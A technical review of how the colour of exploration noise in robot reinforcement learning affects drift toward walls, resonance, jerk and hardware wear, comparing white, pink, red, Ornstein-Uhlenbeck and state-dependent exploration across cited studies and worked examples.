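Many mechanical systems respond more strongly to pushes at some intermediate frequency than to constant pushes or rapid reversals. This effect is called resonance. A child on a swing goes higher if each push comes in time with the motion, as does a load hanging from a robot arm on a cable. The squared response |H(f)|² peaks at the load's natural frequency, and less friction makes the peak taller and narrower. For such a system, noise is most dangerous if much of its power lies near the peak.

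Suppose the load's sideways position in centimetres obeys

x″ = 1.893x′ − 0.990x + 0.1ε

where x, x′ and x″ are the positions at three successive steps. Left alone, the load swings with a period of 20 steps, and each swing is about a tenth smaller than the one before. The table shows how often it is more than 5 cm from the centre once the motion has settled into its long-run pattern.

| φ | Standard deviation | Share of time beyond 5 cm |
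|---|---|---|
| 0 (white noise) | 2.3 cm | 3% |
| 0.73 | 4.2 cm | 23% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 cm | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.5 cm | 0.06% |

Moderate correlation is the most dangerous here, and very strong correlation is safer than no correlation. Among autoregressive noises of equal variance, noise with φ = 0.73 has the most power at the load's natural frequency. Noise with φ = 0.99 changes so slowly that the load mostly hangs slightly to one side and follows the noise.

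Coloured noise behaves similarly. In blocks of 10,000 steps, noise with β = 0.5 has about 1.6 times as much power as white noise at a period of 20 steps. Pink noise has 1.1 times as much, and red noise has only about 1% as much. The result depends on how many steps a swing takes, and therefore on how often the controller acts. If the same arm received five times as many commands per second, the load's period would be 100 steps, and the autoregressive noise with the most power at that period would have φ = 0.94.

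The same action noise can affect two parts of a machine differently. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* describes a real rig in which the action sets the speed of a cart that carries a rod. Slow noise can carry the cart to the end of its track, but it hardly moves the rod while the rod hangs down, because the rod responds to changes in speed. A rod with an effective length of half a metre would swing most strongly when the cart's speed varied at about 0.7 cycles per second. Changing the noise colour could therefore reduce the danger to the cart while increasing the swing of the rod, or do the reverse. The rig had a safeguarding algorithm that prevented harmful operation during training.

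Pinneri and colleagues found signs of a preferred frequency in a much more complicated body, a simulated humanoid learning to stand up from lying down. The successful action sequences had extra power at two to three cycles per second and a spectrum close to β = 1.5, whether the search used noise with β = 2 or β = 4. Their method tests random sequences in a model and executes only the start of the best one, so these spectra describe useful movements rather than harmful ones.

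In the Mountain-Car task, a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth to gain energy. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues chose Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6 and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with σ = 0.5, which earned almost the same return when noise alone drove the car. In training, DDPG, TD3 and SAC all solved the task with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and failed with the Gaussian noise. Building up a swing helped the car reach its goal, but it would be a hazard in a plant with a pressure limit. The experiment does not isolate the effect of resonance, because the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise settles at a standard deviation of about 0.91 before clipping, about 1.5 times that of the Gaussian noise. It also stays on one side of zero for hundreds of steps at a time, so it does not push in time with the swings.

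### Which noise endangers which system

The following table applies the frequency-response rule to common kinds of system, assuming Gaussian noise of equal variance, a fixed policy and no clipping. The results come from linear models rather than measurements.

| System | Effect on the noise | Most dangerous noise |
|---|---|---|
| Joint that reaches a commanded position within one step | Copies it | All colours equally, at any one step |
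| Gripper or cart with commanded velocity | Adds it up once | Red |
| Vehicle with commanded force and little friction | Adds it up twice | Red, though even white noise carries it a distance that grows as N^1.5 |
| System with an overshooting controller | Amplifies reversals | White |
| Lightly damped swinging load | Amplifies its natural frequency | The colour with the most power at that frequency |
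| Balancing robot that its policy cannot yet stabilise | Amplifies any deviation | Red |

López and Cruz's tasks include examples of both of the first two rows. Their Fetch arm takes gripper displacements as actions, while their simulated Shadow Hand has 20 position-controlled actuators. Red noise should therefore increase the arm's reach much more than the fingers'. They measured this reach for the arm but published no such figure for the hand.

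Real machines tend to smooth out fast commands. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the same from work with three robots. Slow noise is therefore more likely than fast noise to cause collisions with walls and end stops, unless the machine has a resonance or a controller that overshoots.

There is little direct evidence on harmful events. The closest comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that can fall over, which belongs in the last row of the table. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues found that Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise covered more of the state space than Gaussian noise in most of their tasks, but less in Hopper. They attribute this to the noise being more likely to topple the robot, though they measured returns and coverage, not falls. At equal σ, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise also has a smaller spread than Gaussian noise for roughly the first 120 steps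 and a larger one afterwards. The result agrees with the derivation, but larger pushes, rather than longer ones, could explain some of the difference.

López and Cruz did many more runs, training 6,000 agents with 49 combinations of starting and final noise colour and one form of state-dependent exploration. They recorded the actions and calculated jerk for every training episode, and for the hand they also recorded actuator force. They could have counted contacts with the workspace limits for each noise colour in the same simulations, but their published measures do not include such a count.

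## Experiments on pink noise and learning performance

Researchers usually compare noise colours to find out which one makes an agent learn best. Their results affect safety indirectly by influencing which noise engineers choose by default, and therefore how far an untrained robot wanders. The studies below measured returns and, in one case, how widely the agent explored, but none counted collisions, broken safety limits or damage.

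### Gaussian against Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise

In 2022, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise then in common use. They trained agents on six simulated tasks with DDPG, TD3, SAC and a version of SAC with a deterministic policy. For every task and algorithm, they tried both kinds of noise, five scales σ from 0.1 to 1.7, and three schedules, one that kept the noise constant and two that shrank it to zero. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, for a total of 14,400 training runs.

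At 100 points in each run they tested the agent with the noise switched off and again with it switched on. The tests without noise measured how good the learned policy was. The tests with noise measured the return during exploration and the coverage, meaning how evenly the agent visited its possible states. They defined coverage as

X = −D(U‖Q) − D(Q‖U)

where U is a uniform distribution over the whole state space, Q is the distribution of the states the agent visited, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Perfectly even coverage scores 0, and less even coverage scores below 0.

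This score is a poor measure of danger. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues tested it on increasingly spread-out artificial data, moving any point outside the limits back to the boundary, much as an agent might overshoot and slide along a wall. The score rose until the data filled the space and then fell. A low score can therefore come from an agent that hardly moves or from one that is stuck at the boundary. A high score doesn't imply safety either, because the uniform target includes dangerous states as well as safe ones.

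Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise gave wider coverage overall, and Gaussian noise gave higher returns during exploration. Both differences were highly significant, although some of the extra coverage may come from the larger spread that the study's Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise reaches later in an episode. The learned policies were about equally good overall (p = 0.40), but Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise produced better ones in Mountain-Car and Hopper, and Gaussian noise did so in Reacher, where an arm has to bring its tip to a target.

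The Hopper result is evidence against judging safety from a learning curve. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was more likely to topple this one-legged robot, and returns during exploration were lower with that noise, but the final policy was better.

The scale of the noise affected the learned policy more than its type did. Across all tasks, scale explained 8.4% of the variance in policy quality and type explained almost none; in Hopper, they explained 66% and 2%. Larger scales tended to widen coverage and worsen the learned policy, with rank correlations of 0.56 and −0.31 when the noise stayed constant during training. Shrinking the noise during training gave better policies than constant noise in four of the six tasks and worse policies in one. Smaller and shrinking noise should also cause fewer accidents in most systems, so a designer can often reduce the risk this way without slowing learning.

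### Pink noise as the default

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (2023) tested noise colours between white and red with SAC and MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), another off-policy algorithm that normally draws independent Gaussian noise. Pink noise significantly outperformed white noise, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and the other alternatives across a wide range of tasks, and the paper recommended it as the default for continuous control. According to López and Cruz, pink noise did about as well as an oracle that picks the best constant colour for each task.

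The paper's explanation uses a bounded integrator, a simulated particle that moves in a box and takes its velocity from the noise. As in the similar simulation by López and colleagues, white noise leaves most of a large box unexplored, and red noise leaves the particle stuck at the walls of a small one. Pink noise mixes short reversals with long sweeps. It works reasonably well in boxes of many sizes, though it need not be the best colour for any particular one. This makes it a useful default, since the designer often doesn't know how far the agent has to travel to find a reward.

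When hitting a wall is dangerous, the designer usually knows how far away the walls are and can choose the noise colour for that distance instead of relying on a default.

### Weaker correlation for PPO

Hollenstein, Martius and Piater asked whether pink noise would also suit PPO, which learns only from data that its current policy collects. They tested eight noise colours, from β = −1, which reverses more often than white noise, to β = 2. They combined each colour with eight numbers of parallel simulations, from 1 to 128. With 16 tasks and 20 seeds, this came to 20,480 runs of about two million steps each.

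Averaged over all the tasks, β = 0.5 worked best. The best colour for a single task varied widely:

| Best colour | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| White (β = 0) | 6 | Balancing a pole on a cart, running with a simulated cheetah |
| β = 0.2 | 2 | Opening a door with a robot hand |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | Swinging a pole up on a cart |
| β = 0.75 | 4 | Hopping, catching a ball in a cup |
| Pink (β = 1) | 1 | Running on two legs |
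| β = 1.25 | 1 | Mountain-Car |
| Red (β = 2) | 1 | Steering a point through a U-shaped maze |

The best noise colour for each task significantly outperformed pink noise in 9 of the 16 tasks, white noise in 8 and β = 0.5 in only 5. The best colour depended on the agent's body as well as its environment. Red noise was best for a point in the U-shaped maze, but white noise was best for a four-legged ant and a swimmer in a maze of the same shape. Unlike the point, which moves wherever its commands push it, the ant has to coordinate its legs to move.

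PPO works best with more weakly correlated noise than SAC and MPO do. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the data and the policy, because correlated noise takes the agent to states that the policy would seldom reach. The noise in a finite sequence also doesn't average exactly to zero. If its average is 0.3, the agent has in effect collected its data with a policy whose actions are all shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. The average is as likely to be positive as negative, but its typical size grows with β.

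Their published algorithm lets us calculate that size. They generated noise in blocks of 1,000 values, and each block has a constant part whose strength is tied to that of the slowest wave. The table gives the typical average of a block and the results of applying the noise to a gripper that moves 0.1ε cm at each step, with a wall 25 cm away on either side and no policy to pull it back.

| Noise | Typical average of a block | Typical displacement after 1,000 steps | Probability of ending beyond a wall |
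|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.03 | 3 cm | Practically zero |
| β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 11 cm | 2% |
| β = 0.75 | 0.18 | 18 cm | 16% |
| Pink | 0.27 | 27 cm | About 35% |
| Red | About 0.5 | About 50 cm | Over 60% |

As before, touching a wall at some point is more likely than ending beyond it. Moving from pink noise to β = 0.5, which the PPO results support, would cut the risk to this gripper by a factor of about 17. Most PPO users, however, would be moving from white noise to β = 0.5, which would introduce a risk that hardly existed before.

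Pooling data from N parallel simulations divides the typical offset by √N because the offsets partly cancel, so pink noise from about six simulations has as small an offset as noise with β = 0.5 from one. The experiments roughly matched this prediction, with the best β being 0.2 for one simulation, 0.5 for two or four, and 0.75 for eight to 32. The best β fell to 0.5 with 64 simulations. Red noise was best with 128, but learning was poor for every colour there because the fixed number of steps left few updates.

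On real hardware, the parallel simulations would be parallel robots. Pooling cancels the offsets in the data, but each robot still executes its own noise in full. A designer who chose a redder noise because it helped a larger fleet learn would therefore increase the danger to every robot in the fleet.

### How colour changes the best policy

The colour of the noise can change which policy is best as well as how quickly the agent finds it. Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues showed this for linear systems with a quadratic cost, a standard test case in control theory because it has exact solutions. They found that the expected cost splits into the cost the system would have without noise, which depends on where the system starts, and a cost from the noise, which is the same for every starting point.

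In a simple example, a gripper's controller removes a tenth of its distance from the target at each step, so that x′ = 0.9x + 0.1ε, and the penalty is the sum of the squared distances over 100 steps. Without noise, the penalty is about 1,700 from a starting distance of 20 cm and about 4 from 1 cm. White noise adds about 5 in both cases, and autoregressive noise that keeps 0.9 of its previous value adds about 45. From 20 cm, either noise adds relatively little, so the best policy is close to the one for a system without noise. From 1 cm, the correlated noise accounts for more than nine tenths of the total, and the agent gains most by adapting its policy to the noise.

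For the arm beside the wall, noise colour therefore affects the policy most around the object the arm is picking up, where it spends its time once it has learned the task. If the object is close to the wall, a change in the policy there could do harm. The designer will normally switch the noise off after training, but the policy's adjustments to the noise remain. A quadratic cost is also an average, so two policies with the same cost can differ in how often they produce a rare deviation large enough to break something.

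### Noise modelled on infants' movements

López and colleagues based their noise colour on the movements of human infants, who also have to learn to control a body by trying things. They analysed 19 video recordings of four infants between 8 and 30 weeks old, lying on their backs and moving freely. Software located the wrists and ankles in each frame. The researchers calculated the power spectrum of the limbs' velocities and fitted a straight line to it on logarithmic axes between 0.1 and 4 cycles per second. The slope of the line gives β, which rose with age from about 0.69 at 8 weeks to 0.88 at 30 weeks on the fitted trend, with a correlation of 0.70. Four infants are a small sample, and the recordings don't show whether this kind of movement helps infants learn.

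They used the trend to design a schedule that raises β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, and called it baby noise. They compared it with white, pink and red noise and with constant β of 0.5 and 0.75, on 12 simulated tasks with SAC and TD3 and 10 seeds for each combination. They also tried Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with TD3. The scores below are average returns over training, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all the noises on the same task.

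| Noise | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Pink | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Red | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | not tested | −0.40 |
| Baby noise, β from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Baby noise had the highest average with both algorithms because it seldom did badly, although it was the best noise in only one of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm. With TD3, it was level with white noise, and pink noise did worse than white.

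López and colleagues also paired each run with a white-noise run that used the same seed. Baby noise won 56% of these pairs, which they report as significantly better than chance at the 5% level. No constant colour won significantly more than half. The evidence for baby noise is borderline, because 56% of 240 pairs is at most 135 wins, and a two-sided binomial test on that result gives a p-value of about 0.06. The experiment supports moderate correlation over red noise much more strongly than it supports the infant schedule over a constant β of 0.75.

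In InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the returns come close to a count of failures. The agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. López and colleagues calculated their scores from the training episodes, with the noise switched on, so a lower score means shorter episodes and therefore more falls in a fixed number of training steps. With SAC, the scores were 0.39 for white noise, 0.27 for pink and −1.43 for red. With TD3, they were 0.21, 0.49 and −0.36, and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise scored −1.77. The pole very probably fell more often during training with red noise than with white or pink, as the linear model of an unstable system predicts. White and pink noise did not differ consistently. The scores don't give the number of falls, or separate falls caused by slower learning from those caused by the noise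 pushing harder.

Red noise was the worst choice for steering a point through a U-shaped maze with SAC and TD3, although it had been the best in the PPO study. The algorithms and simulators differed, and the length of the noise blocks may also matter. López and colleagues generated 10,000 values at a time, ten times as many as Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, so the slowest drift in their red noise lasted ten times as long and could hold the point against a wall for a whole episode. The risk that red noise poses to a robot can therefore differ greatly between experiments.

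### Other comparisons

Other researchers have found smaller effects from strongly correlated noise. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared Ornstein-Uhlenbeck with Gaussian noise in DDPG on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of 28 tasks with simulated bodies. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did better in only 10 tasks, and by a large margin only in two-legged running, which is also the only task in which pink noise performed best with PPO. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) found Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise generally slightly better in its own tasks, but the difference was not significant. López and Cruz found that red and pink noise performed equally well in robot manipulation.

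Pink noise remains a sensible choice for off-policy learning in long episodes, but these results don't show that any one colour is best in general. The gains from choosing the right colour also depend on the task, so whether faster learning justifies extra physical risk has to be judged separately for each robot.

### Faster learning and wider excursions

Correlated noise can change the number of accidents in two opposite ways. Over a whole training run,

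expected accidents = number of episodes × average risk per episode

Wider excursions tend to raise the risk per episode when there is something dangerous at the edge of the workspace, but faster learning can lower the number of episodes. Suppose an arm needs 1,000 episodes with white noise and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wall in each, so one collision is expected. If pink noise halves the number of episodes but triples the risk in each, the expected number of collisions rises to 1.5. If it raises the risk by only half, the expected number falls to 0.75.

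Faster learning reduces the number of training episodes only if someone stops training once the agent has mastered its task. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater gave every noise colour the same number of steps, as learning experiments usually do, so an agent that had mastered its task kept exploring until the steps ran out. Faster learning could still make those later episodes safer, because a competent policy corrects some of the drift. This depends on the reward, because if brushing against the wall doesn't reduce an arm's reward, training gives the arm no incentive to avoid it.

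Wide coverage also helps the agent learn what is dangerous. An arm that bumps the wall gently in its first episodes can learn where the wall is and avoid it for the rest of the run. An arm that stays near the centre may first hit the wall much later and at speed, because its policy has by then learned to make large movements. Early contact helps only if the arm survives it, since an arm whose gearbox breaks in the first collision cannot learn from it.

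To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to record safety costs for each noise colour. No published study appears to have done this, although the necessary measures already exist in safe reinforcement learning. There, the agent receives a cost for every unsafe step in addition to its reward, and is usually trained to keep the total cost below a limit.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) recorded such costs during training for agents with and without optimistic exploration, which steers towards actions that might turn out better than expected. In tasks with a speed limit, both optimistic methods raised the training cost, though the one with a built-in cost constraint stayed within its budget. In navigation tasks with sparse obstacles, exploration made little difference. The paper attributes the violations there mainly to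 the agent underestimating future costs early in training. If the same holds for noise, its colour could matter a great deal in one task and hardly at all in another, so an experiment on a single task would reveal little about its effect in general.

Total cost also doesn't show how unsafe steps are grouped in time, which is what noise colour is most likely to change. Ten isolated unsafe steps and one unbroken stretch of ten have the same total, but a motor that can tolerate a brief overload may burn out in a long one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which would be 1 for the isolated steps and 10 for the stretch. They used this measure to benchmark how safely on-policy and off-policy algorithms explore. A comparison of noise colours would need this measure, the total cost and the share of runs with any violation, because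 red noise could lower one of the three while raising another.

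## Abrupt motion and damage to robots

Exploration noise can wear out a robot that never hits anything, because commands that reverse many times a second strain its motors and gearboxes.

### Why independent noise strains a machine

Jerk, the squared second difference of successive actions, is large when commands reverse from step to step. Suppose the action consists only of noise with variance 1, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between values one and two steps apart. The expected jerk is

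6 − 8ρ₁ + 2ρ₂

For noise with a variance of 1, the formula gives a jerk of 6 if the noise is white and 0.42, about a fourteenth as much, if it is autoregressive with φ = 0.9. The formula also accounts for the jerk of 2.35 that López and Cruz measured when white noise alone drove their simulated Fetch arm. Squashing Gaussian noise with tanh reduces its variance from 1 to about 0.394, which lowers the predicted jerk to 6 × 0.394, or about 2.37.

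The effort that white noise wastes is easy to estimate for a single joint. In many robots, the action sets a target position for each joint, and a controller applies a torque that grows with the gap between the target and the joint's actual position. The humanoid robot in *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a method for adapting a robot's movements on the real machine, works this way. The estimate ignores damping and assumes that the joint closes a tenth of the gap at each step. The table gives standard deviations when the target position varies with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 1 produces one unit of torque.

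| Noise | Joint position | Torque | Change in torque per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.23 | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| φ = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| φ = 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

White noise changes the command when the joint has barely begun to move, so the gap between the joint's commanded and actual positions stays wide and the motor keeps working to close it. If the noise changes slowly, the joint keeps up with the command.

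Faster control makes the problem worse. If the action sets a gripper's velocity and white noise supplies R commands per second, the typical net distance moved in one second is proportional to 1/√R. Raising R from 10 to 1,000 cuts that distance to a tenth and multiplies the reversals by 100. *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korenkevych, Mahmood and colleagues, 2019) describes white noise at high action rates as "effectively locking the robot in place" and warns that the jerky motion damages hardware.

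### Documented damage

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* used SAC to train the neck of David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Four tendons move the neck, and 30 times a second the agent could change the force in each by up to 5 newtons. With independent noise, the researchers had to stop the experiment early because the rapid commands were damaging the tendons, which rubbed against their bearings and would have broken. A safety limit kept every force between 10 and 40 newtons, but it did not limit how often the tendons moved back and forth, so commands that were each within the limit still caused damage together.

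Other records of damage don't isolate the effect of noise. In *ROBEL* (2019), Ahn, Zhu and colleagues built a three-fingered hand and a four-legged walker for learning experiments. Over 12 months at two sites, 29 motors broke in about 14,000 hours of training, or about one every 480 hours. These figures include the robots' development period and cover several learning algorithms. Screws also came loose, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to vibration from repeated impacts.

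Ahn and colleagues also counted how many joints exceeded their position, velocity or current limits in each training episode. Agents that had learned the task still exceeded the limits often. The same counts could be used to compare noise colours, and would measure danger more directly than returns or jerk.

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) designed a four-legged robot with oversized motors so that it could withstand exploration. SAC implementations usually begin with a period of purely random actions. Because such actions could damage the robot, the group shortened this period from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, and the agent learned about as well. A leg still broke during one training run. A screw was missing, which may have overloaded the others. Repeated impacts also wore holes in the feet, but walking causes impacts too, so this wear can't be attributed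 to exploration alone.

### State-dependent exploration

After the experiment with the tendons, the researchers trained the neck with generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which works in four steps:

1. Draw a set of exploration parameters θ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. At each step, compute the features z(s), which are the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer.
3. Add the perturbation θz(s) to the policy's action μ(s).
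4. After n steps, draw a new θ.

The same state always receives the same perturbation until the next draw, so the action changes abruptly only if the features change abruptly. Setting n = 1 gives a new perturbation at every step, as with ordinary noise. Setting n to the length of an episode gives the older method that gSDE generalises. For a given state, the perturbation is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √(σ₁²z₁² + σ₂²z₂² + …). Because this distribution is known, SAC and PPO can adjust each σ during training.

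The perturbation can make a stable controller unstable. Raffin notes that when the policy is linear, gSDE amounts to adding θ to the controller's parameters. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of a gripper's deviation from its target at each step, and each draw of θ adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to this fraction. In 16% of draws the fraction becomes negative, and the controller pushes the gripper away from the target. At a fraction of −0.1, the deviation doubles in about eight steps and would grow 450-fold in 64. Redrawing θ often limits the damage but brings back some of the shaking.

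*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* measured this trade-off on four simulated walking and running robots, with 10 runs of a million steps per setting. Its continuity cost is the average squared change between successive actions, scaled from 0 for a constant action to 100 for one that jumps from limit to limit at every step. For two of the robots, the table shows the return with exploration switched off and the continuity cost during training.

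| Exploration with SAC | Ant: return | Ant: cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| Independent Gaussian | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
| gSDE, once per episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

Redrawing every eight steps cut the cost by a quarter for Ant and a third for Hopper without lowering returns. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was even smoother but gave lower returns. Even without noise, the cost was 40–50% of its level with independent noise, so changing the noise can remove only part of the wear.

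On the real neck, agents each trained for two hours with either gSDE or independent noise passed through a low-pass filter, which removed changes faster than two cycles per second. The two policies were about equally accurate, with average position errors of 2.65 mm for gSDE and 1.98 mm for the filter. The policy trained with the filter was about twice as jittery, at 0.38 compared with 0.20 for gSDE.

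The researchers also used gSDE to train an elastic four-legged robot to walk, in about eight hours of interaction, and a radio-controlled car to drive round a track, in less than half an hour. In all three experiments the reward included a small penalty for abrupt changes, so the robots' smooth motion was not due to gSDE alone. Smooth exploration also did not rule out accidents. An episode ended when the walking robot fell over or a safety driver had to take control of the car.

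### Noise colours that change during training

In November 2026, López and Cruz published a much larger comparison, done in simulation. They tested gSDE and 49 schedules of noise colour, one for each pairing of a starting and a final colour from a set of seven between white and red. The colour changed in 20 equal stages during training in 42 of the schedules and stayed constant in the other seven. They ran each strategy with 30 random seeds on each of four tasks. In three of the tasks, a Fetch arm had to reach a point, push a block, or pick up a block and place it. In the fourth, a Shadow Hand had to rotate a block in its palm.

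They tested each agent 50 times during training, with the noise switched off. Learning efficiency is the average success rate over all 50 tests, and final performance is the average over the last five. The table gives both as differences from white noise, in standard deviations of the white-noise runs. The last column gives jerk during training as a fraction of its value with white noise.

| Exploration | Learning efficiency | Final performance | Jerk |
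|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Pink | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| White to red | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Pink to red | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Red to white | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

Red noise produced a third as much jerk as white noise, and its learning efficiency and final performance did not differ significantly from those of pink noise.

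Most of the gain in learning came from the reaching task, where pink and red noise raised the average success rate from 0.55 to 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. In the pick-and-place task, constant white noise led to significantly faster learning than 15 of the 48 other schedules. López and Cruz suggest that correlated noise may keep the gripper open or closed too long for the robot to discover a grasp.

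Ending training with red noise instead of white noise cut jerk by 40–51%, depending on the task, and changed the average success rate by no more than 0.006. López and Cruz suggest that the weaker noise late in training still affects the robot's motion but no longer changes what it learns.

gSDE did worst at learning, but López and Cruz redrew its parameters only once per episode. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, redrawing every eight steps had given a higher average return than this on all four simulated robots. The result therefore counts against gSDE with very long intervals more than against the method itself.

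Every run also began with 1,000 steps of uniformly random actions, whatever the noise colour. If these actions are independent, their expected jerk is 2, about 17 times that of pure red noise. Anyone using this method on a real arm would have to replace the random start as well as the noise.

### Smoothness against reach

When noise alone drove the Fetch arm, changing from white to red noise cut the jerk 19-fold but raised the average reach from 24.5 cm to 61.4 cm. Red noise therefore strains the motors less than white noise but is more likely to push the arm against a wall.

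Jerk does not measure the risk of overheating a stalled motor. A steady command that presses an arm against a wall has zero jerk, but the motor stalls and heats up. Lupu and colleagues tested this kind of load on a cheaper version of their robot by using a heavy weight to stall its joints while the motors kept pushing. One knee motor reached its cut-off temperature of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes.

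López and Cruz chose red noise because it had the least jerk among the 39 strategies that did not learn significantly worse than the best one. This criterion does not account for how far the arm travels, so it favours strongly correlated noise. Choosing the strategy with the shortest reach from the same 39 would probably result in a much less correlated noise.

Their finding about the end of training suggests that a designer could begin with pink noise or something weaker, since drift is most dangerous early in training, and fade to red as the policy improves. Agents trained with the pink-to-red schedule learned about as well as those trained with constant red noise, and the schedule had a jerk ratio of 0.40. Nobody has tested whether the schedule causes fewer collisions.

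The conflict also depends on keeping the noise at the same scale. Reach grows in proportion to the size of the actions, while jerk grows with the square of that size. Shrinking the red-noise actions to two fifths of their size would bring the Fetch arm's reach back to about 24.5 cm and lower the jerk to about 0.02, less than a hundredth of the white-noise value. But the arm would then lose the longer reach that probably helped it learn the reaching task.

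Another option is to change the shape of the spectrum, since jerk comes mostly from the fastest changes and drift from the slowest. Korenkevych and colleagues generalise autoregressive noise so that each value depends on several previous ones while the variance stays at 1. A second-order example is

εₖ = 1.8εₖ₋₁ − 0.81εₖ₋₂ + 0.062zₖ

where zₖ is a fresh standard Gaussian number. Its expected jerk is 0.0043, about a hundredth of that of first-order noise with φ = 0.9, but over many steps it drifts only 1.4 times as far. It makes the motion much smoother for a moderate increase in reach.

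### From simulated commands to real bodies

López and Cruz calculated jerk from the commands, not from the motion of the simulated bodies, and they used no physical robot. Simulators can also misrepresent rapid motion. Some of Lupu and colleagues' early policies moved forward in simulation by rapidly jittering their feet, which did not work on the real robot. López and Cruz's results also depend on short episodes of 50 or 100 steps and on the minimum noise frequency of one cycle per episode. With a lower minimum, red noise would drift farther, and they say pink noise may remain the better default for long tasks.

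*StairVLA* (2026) calculates jerk from the recorded motion of a real robot's hand and adjusts for the movement's size and duration, so that a movement doesn't count as smooth merely because it is slow or small.

*HumanoidNDM* compared exploration methods on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot while it raised its arms to the sides. The table gives the measured unsteadiness of the robot's joints and of its whole body.

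| Exploration | Joint jitter | Body shaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| Low-frequency changes to the target motion | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on actions | 0.707 | 0.739 |
| Gaussian noise on actions | 1.275 | 1.678 |

Correlated noise therefore reduces shaking on a real robot as well as in simulated commands. The low-frequency method differs from the two action noises in colour, and it also perturbs the robot's target positions and adjusts its own strength. It allows no change faster than one cycle per second, and it removes any constant offset because an offset could make the robot's posture collapse. A shift in a target position doesn't accumulate from step to step as a shift in velocity does, so this slow noise need not move a limb farther and farther away. Motor overheating and collisions with the surroundings still occasionally interrupted the real-robot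 experiments.

### Filters, penalties and slower control

A low-pass filter can smooth the actions without increasing drift. Suppose the robot executes nine tenths of its previous action plus one tenth of the new command. For white noise, this filter divides jerk by about 270 and leaves long-run drift unchanged, because slow variations pass through at full strength. Autoregressive noise with the same correlation but a variance of 1 drifts 4.4 times as far.

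The filter also delays the policy's commands. Ten steps after the policy outputs a braking command, the action has changed by only 65% of the commanded amount, which could be too slow to keep the arm from hitting a nearby wall. Korenkevych and colleagues add that a filter makes the link between an action and its consequence less direct, and that the agent usually cannot observe the filter's memory of past actions. Filtering only the noise avoids these problems and amounts to using correlated noise at a smaller scale.

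Penalties make the policy itself smoother. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) penalised a policy for choosing different actions in successive or similar states. An earlier controller for their drone had produced such rapid oscillations that the motors could overheat. With the penalties, the drone used almost 80% less power. Ordinary filters had behaved inconsistently when used with their neural-network controllers. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses similar penalties for the same reason.

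Independent noise added to a policy shakes the robot during training, however smooth the policy is. A penalty in the reward can lead SAC to reduce its noise, but it then explores less. Such penalties also need careful tuning. *HumanoidNDM* reports that a competing method was sensitive to its penalty on action changes and required a search for a suitable value in every setting.

Sending commands less often reduces the number of reversals but makes the robot slower to correct errors. For a gripper with commanded velocity, holding each random command for k steps also multiplies the long-run drift by √k, so slower control likewise makes motion smoother but carries the gripper farther. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 25 and 50 commands per second on a small drone whose flights often ended when it drifted into an obstacle. The drone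 learned faster per flight at 50 commands per second.

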